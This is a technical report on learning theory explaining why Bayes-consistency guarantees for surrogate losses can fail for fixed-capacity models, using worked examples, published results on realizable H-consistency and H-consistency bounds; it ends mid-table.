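# Why guarantees for unbounded learners break down for finite neural networks

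## Learners with unlimited capacity and learners with a fixed architecture

Mathematically, a machine-learning system is a function from inputs to predictions. Its designers choose a family of candidate functions and a numerical penalty for bad predictions, then run a procedure that searches the family for a function with a low penalty. Much of the theory describes an idealised search over every possible function. In a real neural network, however, engineers fix the layers and connections beforehand and training adjusts only the weights, so the search covers only the functions that some setting of the weights can produce.

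Theorems about the idealised search may not apply when the learner searches a smaller family of functions. One well-known group of these theorems concerns surrogate losses, which are easily optimised stand-ins for the error rate one cares about. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, writes that their guarantee "is not relevant" when the family is anything other than the full set of functions. The theorems remain true, but one has to work out case by case how much of each conclusion holds for a smaller family, and that requires some vocabulary.

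### Loss, hypothesis class and the best available predictor

Suppose a forecaster reads a barometer each evening and gives a probability of rain for the next day. Low, medium and high readings are equally common. Rain follows a low reading 90% of the time, and a medium or high reading 30% of the time.

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a single prediction was. Under squared loss, a forecast of 0.8 has a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The *expected loss* is the long-run average loss over all the evenings the forecaster will face.

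The *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of functions a learner can choose from. Suppose our forecaster codes the readings as −1, 0 and 1 and uses only straight-line rules, which forecast a + b × reading. H then contains every such line, and the two numbers a and b specify each one. For a neural network, H contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. Many settings may give the same function, and there can be billions of weights.

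The *Bayes-optimal predictor* has the lowest expected loss among all functions, whatever their complexity. Here it forecasts the true frequencies, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Its expected loss is 0.17 rather than zero, since the barometer leaves the weather uncertain and no function of the reading can change that. (Strictly, "all functions" means all measurable functions, a condition that excludes only pathological cases.)

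The *best-in-class error* is the lowest expected loss that any member of H can reach. The best straight line gives forecasts of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and has an expected loss of 0.19.

A problem is *realizable* (some statisticians say "well-specified") if the true function lies in H, and *misspecified* if it does not. The rain problem is misspecified because no line matches frequencies of 90%, 30% and 30%. It would be realizable if the frequencies were 90%, 60% and 30%, which a line matches exactly.

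### Three sources of error

When a trained model does worse than the Bayes-optimal predictor, there are three places to look. The standard accounting comes from Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, who write the shortfall as a sum:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error is the best-in-class error minus the Bayes-optimal error. For the straight-line forecaster it is 0.19 − 0.17 = 0.02. Estimation error arises because the learner has a finite sample. The line that best fits ten evenings of records will probably not be the line that best fits the climate. Optimisation error arises when training stops before it has found the best fit to the sample. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still organises the theory of deep networks around these three terms, though it combines them in an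 upper bound rather than an exact sum.

More data shrinks the estimation error, and more computing time shrinks the optimisation error. Neither changes the approximation error, which depends only on the function class, the loss and the data distribution. Bottou and Bousquet treat a positive approximation error as normal, remarking that the optimal function "is unlikely to belong to the family" a designer has picked. The rest of this report concerns approximation error, so it assumes infinite data and perfect training unless it mentions a limit on one of them.

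Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms*, calls a learner nonparametric if its approximation error vanishes as the training set grows, whatever the data distribution. One example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the training examples and labels a new input by a vote among the k stored inputs closest to it. The memory such a predictor uses tends to grow with the data. If k also grows, but more slowly than the number of examples, the nearest-neighbour rule's error converges to the Bayes-optimal error.

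Learners with unlimited capacity can converge slowly. If label probabilities do not change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, the typical gap between such a learner's error and the Bayes-optimal error shrinks like m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of examples and d the number of input features. With ten features, reducing the gap to 0.1 takes roughly 10^11 examples. A learner with a fixed parametric class approaches the best error in its class at a rate of about 1/√m, so it needs only about a hundred examples to come within 0.1 of that error. But for any such class, as Cesa-Bianchi notes, there is a distribution on which a perfect predictor exists and the best error in the class still exceeds a fixed positive constant. Universal approximation theorems establish that a large enough network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded region. This does not remove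 the problem for a fixed architecture, because the theorems let the network grow.

### Minimising the loss one input at a time

A restricted class can do worse than add a little error everywhere, because restricted learners cannot take a step that is available to unrestricted ones.

Write r(z, x) for the expected loss of predicting z at input x, averaging over the outcomes that can follow x. With finitely many inputs, the expected loss of a function f is

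R(f) = Σ P(x) · r(f(x), x)

with one term for each input x. The value f(x) appears in its own term and nowhere else. A learner that may pick any function can therefore treat every input as a separate problem: find the z that makes r(z, x) smallest, set f(x) equal to it, and go on to the next input.

With infinitely many inputs, the sum becomes an integral, and the step takes more care. In *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions*, Bùi and Combettes (2023) point out that the average of the separate minima is in general only a lower bound on the lowest average loss a family of functions can achieve, and they give conditions under which the two are equal. A standard condition is that the family be *decomposable*. *Convex integral functionals of regular processes* (2015) defines this to mean that replacing any member's values on any measurable set of inputs with those of any bounded measurable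 function produces another member. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reproduces a theorem that, under mild technical conditions, a function in a decomposable family minimises the total loss exactly when it minimises the loss at almost every individual input.

The set of all measurable functions is decomposable, but the set of functions a fixed network can compute is not, because the inputs share weights. Changing the weights to improve the output on one set of inputs will usually alter the output on others. The straight-line forecaster has the same limitation. The best line overstates the chance of rain after a medium reading by 0.2. Lowering the whole line by 0.2 corrects that forecast but leaves the forecasts for low and high readings 0.3 too low, and the excess loss rises from 0.02, the approximation error, to 0.06. In *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, Mao, Mohri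 and Zhong (2024) call the difference between the best-in-class loss and the average loss from choosing the best member of H separately for each input the *minimizability gap*. The gap is zero for the class of all measurable functions.

An even simpler class shows how the trade-off gets settled. Suppose that 99% of inputs have target 0 and 1% have target 1, that the inputs themselves reveal which is which, and that the predictor must give one number c to all of them. Its expected squared loss is

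0.99 · c² + 0.01 · (1 − c)²

which is smallest at c = 0.01, where it equals 0.0099. The predictor is almost exactly right on the common inputs and almost maximally wrong on the rare ones. A trillion further examples would give the same answer. An unrestricted learner outputs 0 on the common inputs and 1 on the rare ones, and makes no error at all.

For a learner that can only output a constant, the best constant depends on the loss. Under absolute error it is 0, which is the correct output for the common inputs only. Under the fourth power of the error it is about 0.18, and under squared loss with each mistake on a rare input counted 99 times, it is 0.5. None of these changes would affect the unrestricted learner, which still outputs 0 and 1, and neither would raising the share of rare inputs from 1% to 40%. Once the class is restricted, the loss and the proportions of the data determine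 how the error is distributed across inputs. Theorems for unlimited capacity can leave both out, which is a large part of why they look so simple.

Language models offer less artificial cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. The model receives the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" equally often, and the correct continuations are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must assign the same next-word probabilities to both. Shifting probability from "his" to "her" raises its accuracy on the first prompt but lowers it by the same amount on the second, so its error rate cannot fall below one half.

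The best trigram model also depends on the loss. If three quarters of the prompts began with "She", the trigram model with the lowest error rate would always output "her" and be wrong on 25% of prompts. The one that minimizes log loss, the usual training loss for language models, would give "her" a probability of 75%, and its samples would be wrong 37.5% of the time.

Trigram models are obsolete, but Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, they mixed ordinary web text with 320,000 synthetic biographies, each giving an invented person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter of the mix or less, and began to improve steadily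 only once their share passed 30%. At a share of 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues extended training until each biography had come up about 3,000 times.

Their explanation is that a model of bounded capacity minimises its average loss by using each unit of capacity where it reduces the loss most. Below some frequency, storing biographies reduces the loss less than using the same capacity for web text. This fits the finding that the same architecture does memorise biographies when their share is higher. H therefore contains functions that encode the biographies, but on this account none that also predict web text as well as before. However, the experiment does not perfectly isolate approximation error. Gu and colleagues also found that the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows exponentially or faster as the biographies become rarer, so slow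 optimisation may account for some of the effect.

### Shifted data and wrong objectives

People often mistake failures caused by limited capacity for failures with other causes, and vice versa. One of these other causes is a difference between the training data and the data encountered in deployment. In the simplest version, *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each input stays the same.

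If the problem is realizable, covariate shift does little harm. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, under regularity conditions, maximum likelihood on the training data with no correction for the shift is optimal among all algorithms up to a constant factor. The input-by-input argument suggests that this is because a predictor that is right at every input stays right when the proportions of inputs change. In a misspecified problem, the fitted predictor trades off errors across inputs according to their training proportions, and the guarantee fails.

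*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows how badly least squares can fail under covariate shift. Its example, in round numbers, uses a class of just two functions. The first is off by 0.1 at every input. The second is exact on 96% of the training inputs and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the other 4%. The first has an average squared error of 0.01 and the second has slightly less, so least squares with infinite data selects the second. If all the inputs in deployment come from that 4%, the squared error is nearly 0.25, about 25 times that of the first function.

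Limited capacity and distribution shift are separate causes of error, but their effects can multiply. Whether they do depends partly on the fitting rule. Amortila and colleagues prove that a different procedure, which compares candidate functions only on inputs where their predictions differ by a clear margin, avoids the multiplication. No amount of capacity helps if some deployment inputs never occur in training, because the training loss doesn't constrain predictions on those inputs and an unrestricted learner may output anything there.

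Telling the causes apart in a real system is harder. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and counted one. Assuming that the two systems had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that a poor model is probably a bigger factor here than unfamiliar prompts. But they use "poor model" both when the model class contains no good function and when it contains one that training did not find, and the letter-counting result is consistent with either case.

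Limited capacity can also be confused with a wrong objective. Kalai and colleagues observe that most language-model benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They show that abstaining is never optimal under that rule, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A learner with unlimited capacity would therefore guess too, and would do so more reliably than a small network. The remedy is to change the scoring. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half, and that holds for a learner of any capacity.

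## Losses proved consistent that pick bad classifiers

Engineers who train a classifier usually care about its error rate, the share of inputs it labels wrongly, but training minimises a different quantity. With two labels, coded as +1 and −1, the model computes a score f(x) for each input and predicts the sign of that score. Multiplying the score by the true label y gives the *margin*, y · f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The error rate depends only on the sign of the margin, so it stays flat as the weights change and then jumps, which leaves an optimiser no slope to follow. Even finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, which means that no known efficient method works on every dataset.

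Surrogate losses avoid this problem. A margin loss replaces the count of errors with the average of φ(y · f(x)), where φ is a convex (bowl-shaped) curve that falls as the margin y · f(x) rises through zero. Logistic loss uses φ(v) = ln(1 + e^(−v)). Support vector machines use hinge loss, which has φ(v) = max(0, 1 − v). However, the function f with the lowest average φ may not make the fewest errors.

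### The classical theorem

A surrogate loss is *Bayes-consistent* if, whatever the data distribution, a learner with unlimited capacity that drives the loss's expected value to its minimum over all functions also drives the error rate to the Bayes-optimal rate. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) proved that the common convex losses are Bayes-consistent. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) proved that a convex loss φ is Bayes-consistent if and only if it is differentiable at zero and φ′(0) < 0. The same three had stated this result more briefly in *Large margin classifiers* (2003), and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) quotes it in this form.

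Hinge, logistic, exponential and squared loss all pass the test. A loss can fail it by having a kink at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(−2v) for negative margins v and e^(−v) for positive ones. It is convex and always decreasing, yet its minimiser gives a score of zero to every input whose probability of a + label lies between one third and two thirds, so inputs with probabilities of 40% and 60% get the same score.

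The proof starts with a single input x, at which the label is + with probability η. The expected loss of giving it the score α is

C(α) = η · φ(α) + (1 − η) · φ(−α)

and the slope of C at α = 0 is (2η − 1) · φ′(0). If + is the likelier label, then 2η − 1 is positive and the slope is negative, so a small positive score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. C is convex, so every negative score has a higher expected loss than zero. The best score is therefore positive, which matches the prediction of the Bayes-optimal classifier. If − is the likelier label, the same argument gives a negative score.

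Only the step from one input to all inputs needs unlimited capacity, because it relies on minimising the loss separately at each input. A function whose total loss is close to the minimum over all functions must then be close to the minimum at nearly every input. A wrong sign at x adds at least C(0) − min C to the loss at that input. So wrong signs can remain only on rare inputs, or on inputs where the two labels are almost equally likely, so a wrong guess hardly raises the error rate.

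Both papers express this as an inequality. For hinge loss, a classifier's excess error rate is at most its excess loss. For squared loss, the excess error rate is at most the square root of the excess loss. "Excess" means the amount above the minimum over all functions. Bartlett and colleagues "assume that F is the set of all measurable functions", where F is the hypothesis class.

The inequality holds for any function, including one that a tiny network computes, but a restricted learner may be unable to bring the excess loss near zero. Zhang makes this explicit by adding a term for the approximation error of the learner's function class, measured in the surrogate loss. Zhang applied this to kernel methods whose function class grows richer with the data, so the term vanishes in the limit.

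### One weight and two inputs

A class with a single weight is enough to show how badly things can go. Let H contain the functions h(x) = wx. Suppose that 80% of inputs are x = 1 with label +, and the other 20% are x = 10 with label −. Any positive w gives both inputs a positive score and errs on 20% of the data. Any negative w gives both a negative score and errs on 80%. The expected surrogate loss is

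L(w) = 0.8 · φ(w) + 0.2 · φ(−10w)

and its slope at w = 0 is

L′(0) = 0.8 · φ′(0) − 2 · φ′(0) = −1.2 · φ′(0)

The classical condition makes φ′(0) negative, so L′(0) is positive and some negative w has a lower loss than w = 0. Because L is convex, no positive w does. Minimizing any convex loss that the theorem proves consistent therefore gives a negative w, and the resulting classifier is wrong 80% of the time.

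| Loss | φ(v) | Best w | Expected loss at best w | Expected loss at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − v) | −0.100 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−v)) | −0.131 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Exponential | e^(−v) | −0.083 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Squared | (1 − v)² | −0.058 | 0.93 | 1 |

This happens because both inputs share the weight w. Near w = 0, a small change in w moves the score at x = 10 ten times as far as the score at x = 1. The rarer inputs therefore push w one way with strength 0.2 × 10 = 2, while the common ones push it the other way with strength 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The error rate doesn't depend on the size of a score, so it gives the rare inputs no such advantage. An unrestricted learner would give x = 1 a positive score and x = 10 a negative one and make no mistakes.

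None of this contradicts the theorem. The lowest hinge loss of any function on these data is 0, and the lowest in H is 0.88. The inequality therefore allows the function in H with the lowest hinge loss an error rate of up to 88%, and its actual rate is 80%.

Adding an intercept removes the failure. With h(x) = wx + b, setting w = −1 and b = 5 gives scores of 4 and −5, which classify both inputs correctly, so the problem is now realizable. More generally, w and b can be chosen to give any pair of scores at these inputs. H therefore contains every possible function on the two inputs, and the classical theorem applies.

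The class wx forces the two scores to have the same sign and forces the second to be ten times the first. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) studies these two kinds of restriction separately. With only the first restriction, the best pair of non-negative scores under hinge loss is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 10, with an expected loss of 0.2. The best pair of negative scores has a loss of about 0.8, so minimizing hinge loss would pick the better classifier. The paper proves that hinge losses are the only ones that can be relied on to do this when a class limits only which sets of inputs can receive a + label. If the class also limits the functional form of the scores, even hinge loss can fail, as it does for wx. The weights of a neural network impose both kinds of restriction.

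### What a margin can guarantee

Adding an intercept does not always solve the problem. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives an example on the real line in which the learner may use one. In a version with round numbers, 49.5% of inputs sit at a small positive number M with label +, and 49.5% sit at −M with label −. A further 0.5% sit at 1 with label −, and 0.5% sit at −1 with label +. The rule "predict + to the right of zero" errs on 1% of the data. But if M is less than 1/99, minimizing any Bayes-consistent convex loss gives a line that slopes the other way and errs on 99%. By making the inputs at 1 and −1 rarer still, the paper shows that for any convex loss the error rate can come arbitrarily close to 1 even though some linear rule is almost perfect.

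In this example nearly all the data lie very close to the boundary between the labels. Ben-David and colleagues therefore ask what minimizing a surrogate loss can guarantee when some linear rule classifies most inputs correctly by a wide margin. They scale the inputs to lie within distance 1 of the origin and assume that some weight vector of length at most B gives a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of the data. A small B means that the two labels are well separated.

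The guarantee for hinge loss follows from bounding the good rule's loss. The rule has zero hinge loss wherever its margin is at least 1. Elsewhere its margin is at least −B, so its loss is at most B + 1. Its expected hinge loss is therefore at most (B + 1)ν, and the minimiser's is no higher. Since every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, the minimiser's error rate is also at most (B + 1)ν.

For example, with B = 9 and ν = 0.5%, hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 5%. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no convex loss can guarantee an error rate below (B + 1)ν/2 or one half, whichever is smaller, which is 2.5% here. In the example with four groups of points, the common inputs have a margin of 1 only if B exceeds 99, and with ν = 1% the guarantee then allows an error rate of 100%.

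Under this analysis, losses that the classical theorem treats alike have worst-case errors that grow at different rates with B. For logistic loss, the worst-case error grows roughly in proportion to B, much as it does for hinge loss. For squared hinge loss it grows at least as fast as B², and for exponential loss at least as fast as e^B, until the error rate reaches a constant level. These are worst cases over all distributions, so they do not show that exponential loss performs badly on any particular dataset.

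The upper bound for hinge loss does not depend on the rules being linear, and Ben-David and colleagues note that it extends to any hypothesis class whose scores stay within the same range. It therefore covers a fixed neural network with bounded scores. Suppose the scores stay between −20 and 20, and some setting of the weights achieves a margin of at least 1 on 99.9% of inputs. The setting with the lowest expected hinge loss then misclassifies at most 2.1% of inputs. But applying this guarantee requires knowing that such a good setting exists, and the guarantee weakens quickly as ν grows. If the best available setting missed the margin on 5% of inputs, the bound would be 105%, which is higher than any possible error rate.

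### When a perfect classifier exists

When ν is zero, some member of H labels every input correctly. This is called the realizable case. With two labels, hinge and logistic loss are then safe to minimize, provided the class allows scores to be scaled up. Multiplying a perfect classifier's scores by a large enough constant brings its expected loss arbitrarily close to zero. Every mistake has a loss of at least φ(0), which is 1 for hinge loss and about 0.69 for logistic loss, so a classifier with an expected loss near zero makes almost no mistakes.

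Ben-David and colleagues state this too broadly, for every convex loss with a negative slope at zero. Squared loss penalises a correct score for being too large, so scaling up does not help it. Suppose half of the inputs are at 0 with label −, 30% are at 1 with label +, and 20% are at 100 with label +. A cut at 0.5 separates the labels perfectly. The least-squares line, fitted with an intercept, must give a score near 1 at 100, so it is almost flat between 0 and 1. It gives the inputs at 1 a score of about −0.25, which misclassifies all of them.

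Label noise also matters. If the same input sometimes carries one label and sometimes the other, the problem is not realizable, even if the class contains the Bayes-optimal classifier. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) proves that, for linear rules, containing the Bayes-optimal classifier does not guarantee consistency. For any non-negative margin loss, there is a distribution on which a linear rule is Bayes-optimal, but the weight vector with the lowest expected loss is almost perpendicular to the correct one. The paper also finds that first aggregating several labels for each input restores consistency. This makes sense because a majority vote over many labels removes most of the noise and moves the problem towards the realizable case.

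With more than two classes, even noiseless data and a perfect linear classifier do not make every consistent loss safe. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, compared two losses for models that compute one score per class and predict the class with the highest score. The first is one-vs-all logistic loss. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the logistic losses, so it is low when the correct class has a score far above zero and every other class has a score far below zero. The second is the Crammer-Singer loss,

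max(0, 1 − score of the correct class + highest score among the other classes)

which is zero as soon as the correct class leads by at least 1.

Long and Servedio rely on Zhang (2004), *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods*, for the consistency of the first loss. They show that the second, the Crammer-Singer loss, is not Bayes-consistent, using a single input that belongs to three classes with probabilities 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. Nearly equal scores have almost the same loss but may favour one of the less likely classes, which raises the error rate from 4/7 to 5/7.

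Someone following the classical theory would choose the first loss, which is consistent. Long and Servedio tested both losses on data that a linear model can classify perfectly. The data had 10 classes and 100 input dimensions, and each input's label was the class whose target weight vector gave the highest score. They built the ten target vectors from only two underlying directions, so many classes had similar vectors. They trained linear models on 10,000 examples, tested them on another 10,000, and repeated the process five times with new targets. The consistent loss reached an average accuracy of 87.5%, and the inconsistent one reached 94.4%. In one run the figures were 82.6% and 94.2%.

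Some of this gap could come from estimation or optimisation error, because the sample and the training run are finite. Long and Servedio therefore also prove that a gap remains with infinite data and perfect training. Their construction uses eight points spaced evenly around a circle, each with its own class. The points alternate between common ones, with probability 1/5 each, and rare ones, with probability 1/20 each. A linear model scores each class by multiplying the input by that class's weight vector, with no intercept. Such a model can classify every point correctly by using each class's own point as its weight vector, which gives every point a score of 1 for its own class and at most 0.71 for any other.

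One loss their theorem covers is a quadratic relative of one-vs-all logistic loss. It subtracts the correct class's score and adds half the sum of all the squared scores. The loss is lowest when each class's weight vector is that class's own point multiplied by twice the class's probability, so the vectors have length 0.4 for common classes and 0.1 for rare ones. At a rare point, the correct class scores 0.1, while each of the two neighbouring common classes scores 0.4 × 0.71, or about 0.28. All four rare points are therefore misclassified, for an error rate of 1/5.

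Long and Servedio prove that one-vs-all logistic loss also misclassifies all the rare points, with an error rate of at least 1/5. An unrestricted learner minimising the same loss would get all eight points right, however rare some of them were.

The Crammer-Singer loss avoids this failure because it depends only on differences between scores. In the perfect classifier just described, the correct class leads by at least 0.29 at every point. Multiplying all the weights by 3.5 raises the lead above 1 and brings the Crammer-Singer loss to exactly zero. The same multiplication also raises the positive scores of the neighbouring classes, and one-vs-all logistic loss penalises a positive score for a wrong class even when the correct class scores higher.

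Long and Servedio turn this into a general result about a property they call *realizable H-consistency*: whenever some member of H classifies perfectly, driving the loss to its minimum over H drives the error rate to zero. They prove that the Crammer-Singer loss has this property for every class that is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying any function in the class by a constant gives another function in the class. The proof is the scaling argument again. A perfect classifier, scaled up far enough, has a loss near zero, and every mistake has a loss of at least 1. (Full H-consistency drops the condition that a perfect member exists, and the H-consistency bounds that Zhong studies put numbers on it.)

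They add that the result holds for a deep network of any given architecture, as long as the output nodes have no squashing function to confine the scores to a fixed range. Scaling the weights of the last layer then scales every score. A penalty or cap on large weights would limit this scaling.

The negative result does not apply to most neural classifiers, because they use softmax cross-entropy, also known as multiclass logistic loss, instead of one-vs-all logistic loss. Softmax cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, so scaling up a perfect classifier drives the loss to zero, while each mistake has a loss of at least ln 2. It is both Bayes-consistent and realizable H-consistent for linear scores. However, realizable H-consistency only helps when some classifier in the class is perfect. With two classes, softmax cross-entropy is logistic loss applied to the difference between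 the two scores. If that difference has the form wx, minimizing the loss selects the classifier that errs on 80% of the data in the two-input example.

### Changing the scoring functions instead of the loss

Zhang and Agarwal, in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (2020), dispute Long and Servedio's description of their result as an inconsistent loss beating a consistent one. Zhang and Agarwal point out that the Crammer-Singer loss goes wrong only when no class has a probability of at least one half. In a realizable problem, the correct class has probability 1 at every input, so minimizing either loss over all functions leads to the Bayes-optimal classifier. The difference in performance must then come from how each loss combines with the linear scores. This makes the result less paradoxical, but the experiment and the proof still hold.

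They explain the failure geometrically. In a linear model with several classes, each class occupies a region with flat sides, one for each neighbouring class, so the boundary between one class and all the rest is usually bent. One-vs-all logistic loss trains each class's score to be positive inside its region and negative outside, but a linear function can only change sign along a straight line. The individual yes-or-no problems can therefore be misspecified even when the multiclass problem is realizable.

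Adding an intercept sometimes closes the gap, as it would for one-vs-all logistic loss on the eight points, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. It doesn't help when a class lies between others, and the models in Long and Servedio's experiment already had intercepts.

Zhang and Agarwal keep the loss and change the functions. They start from ordinary linear scores g and define a new score for each class:

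new score of class y = g(y) − highest g among the other classes

The new score is positive exactly when class y wins, so its boundary matches the edges of the region where y wins. It uses the same weights as before, and the class with the highest new score is also the class with the highest g, so the final classifier is still linear. Zhang and Agarwal prove that minimising one-vs-all logistic loss over these new scores drives the error rate to zero whenever a perfect linear classifier exists. In effect, the construction moves the comparison between classes from the Crammer-Singer loss into the scoring function. It also works with other families of functions.

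In a test with two input dimensions, four classes and 10,000 training examples, the change raised accuracy from 88.6% to 98.6%. In a second test, with 100 dimensions and 10 classes, the one-vs-all losses again approached perfect accuracy only with the new scores. Both tests used artificial data generated by a linear model, as the theorem requires.

Zhang and Agarwal also tested the new scores on seven standard datasets, including handwritten digits and small photographs, where no linear model is perfect and the theorem does not apply. With a one-vs-all version of hinge loss, the new scores improved accuracy on all seven, in one case from 61% to 78%. With one-vs-all logistic loss, accuracy rose on five datasets and fell on two, including the photographs, where it dropped from 40.7% to 37.6%. Zhang and Agarwal do not recommend the method for practical use. The new scores make the optimisation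 problem non-convex and training two to three times slower, and softmax cross-entropy and the Crammer-Singer loss generally do about as well with ordinary linear scores.

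## H-consistency bounds: guarantees for a restricted class of functions

The classical theorem assumes a learner that can pick any function, and realizable H-consistency assumes a class that contains a perfect classifier. Many trained networks meet neither condition. In 2022 Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong began proving inequalities, which they call H-consistency bounds, that account for the learner's class and hold for every data distribution. Zhong's dissertation brings together the main results for classification.

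### The general inequality

Write err(h) for the error rate of a classifier h and L(h) for its expected surrogate loss. Let err\*(H) and L\*(H) be the lowest values that any member of H can reach. An H-consistency bound has the form

err(h) − err\*(H) + M_err(H) ≤ Γ( L(h) − L\*(H) + M_L(H) )

for every h in H and every distribution. Γ is a fixed function that starts at Γ(0) = 0, never decreases and is concave, meaning that it flattens out or stays straight as it rises. It depends on the loss and the class. The two M terms are minimizability gaps:

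M_L(H) = L\*(H) − the average, over inputs x, of the lowest expected loss at x that any member of H can reach

and M_err(H) is the same quantity for the error rate.

If H contains every function, both gaps are zero. L\*(H) and err\*(H) are then the lowest values for any function at all, and the inequality becomes

excess error rate ≤ Γ(excess loss)

which is the classical result. For hinge loss, Γ(s) = s.

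For a smaller class, L\*(H) cancels on the right-hand side because it appears once with a minus sign and once inside the gap, and err\*(H) cancels on the left in the same way. The inequality therefore compares h with the best the learner could do by choosing a different member of H for each input, which may be better than any single member can do.

### The logistic bound and the square-root rate

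The proof of the bound for logistic loss, like the classical proof, starts with a single input. Suppose the more likely label for that input has probability η. Choosing the other label raises the error rate there from 1 − η to η, an increase of t = 2η − 1.

The expected logistic loss at the input is lowest when the score favours the likelier label by ln(η/(1 − η)). The loss is then −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η), which is the entropy of the label. Among scores with the wrong sign, those closest to zero have the lowest loss, about ln 2. A wrong sign therefore adds at least

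T(t) = ln 2 − entropy = ½(1 + t) ln(1 + t) + ½(1 − t) ln(1 − t)

to the loss. If the likelier label has a probability of 70%, for example, a wrong sign adds 0.4 to the error rate and at least 0.082 to the loss.

The next step averages over inputs. T is convex, so T of the average extra error is at most the average extra loss. Since T(t) is never less than t²/2, this gives

average extra error ≤ √(2 × average extra loss)

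If functions in H can produce any score at any given input, the two averages are the two sides of the general inequality, and Γ(s) = √(2s).

The square root makes the guarantee weak when the extra loss is small. To guarantee an extra error of at most 1%, the extra hinge loss must be at most 0.01, but the extra logistic loss must be at most 0.00005. The difference comes from inputs whose labels are nearly a coin flip. If one label has probability 51%, a wrong sign adds 0.02 to the error rate and at least 0.02 to the hinge loss, but it may add only 0.0002 to the logistic loss. This is because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its minimum.

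No smooth loss does better in the worst case. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that T(t) grows in proportion to t² near zero for softmax cross-entropy and for every convex margin loss that has a continuous second derivative and a non-zero slope and curvature at zero. But the worst case arises only when labels are nearly equally likely. If every input has a label that is at least 90% likely, the extra error is at most about 2.2 times the extra logistic loss.

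### Which classes the bounds cover

Zhong works out Γ for six losses, both for linear functions with an intercept and for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero. Both classes have caps on the size of their weights. More general theorems cover any *complete* class, meaning one whose members' scores at each input range over all real numbers. Networks of any depth form a complete class if their output has an unrestricted bias term, since changing the bias can move the score at any one input to any value. With more than two labels, the theorems also require the class to treat the labels symmetrically.

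The two-label theorems do not apply if some input can receive only one predicted label. They therefore exclude a network whose final score passes through a ReLU, because that score is never negative. With more than two labels, some losses have no useful bound. Zhong shows this for the Crammer-Singer loss, which does have a bound when the problem is realizable. The Crammer-Singer loss still beat a Bayes-consistent loss in Long and Servedio's experiment.

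Completeness is a weak condition because it concerns one input at a time. The class of functions wx is complete on the inputs x = 1 and x = 10 because it can produce any score at either one, but it cannot produce most pairs of scores at both. A complete class has the same lowest loss at each input as the class of all functions. Its minimizability gap therefore equals its approximation error, and the H-consistency bound is just the classical inequality applied to members of H.

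The new theorems improve more on the classical inequality when the class limits the size of scores. Let H contain every function with values between −0.5 and 0.5, and suppose that each input always has the same label. The lowest hinge loss in H is 0.5, so the classical inequality guarantees only that the function with this loss has an error rate of at most 50%. The lowest hinge loss that H can reach at each input separately is also 0.5, so the gap is zero. Γ(s) is 2s for this class, and the H-consistency bound guarantees that the same function has an error rate of 2 × 0 = 0. Γ accounts for the cap on scores because the cap applies to each input separately. Limits that tie inputs together, such as shared weights, affect the gap instead.

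### The gap in the two-input example

In the previous section's two-input example with h(x) = wx, minimising the logistic loss gives a classifier that is wrong 80% of the time. The quantities in the bound are as follows, with the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| | Logistic loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum for each input separately | 0 | 0 |
| Best in class | 0.656 | 0.2 |
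| Minimizability gap | 0.656 | 0.2 |
| Classifier that minimises logistic loss | 0.656 | 0.8 |

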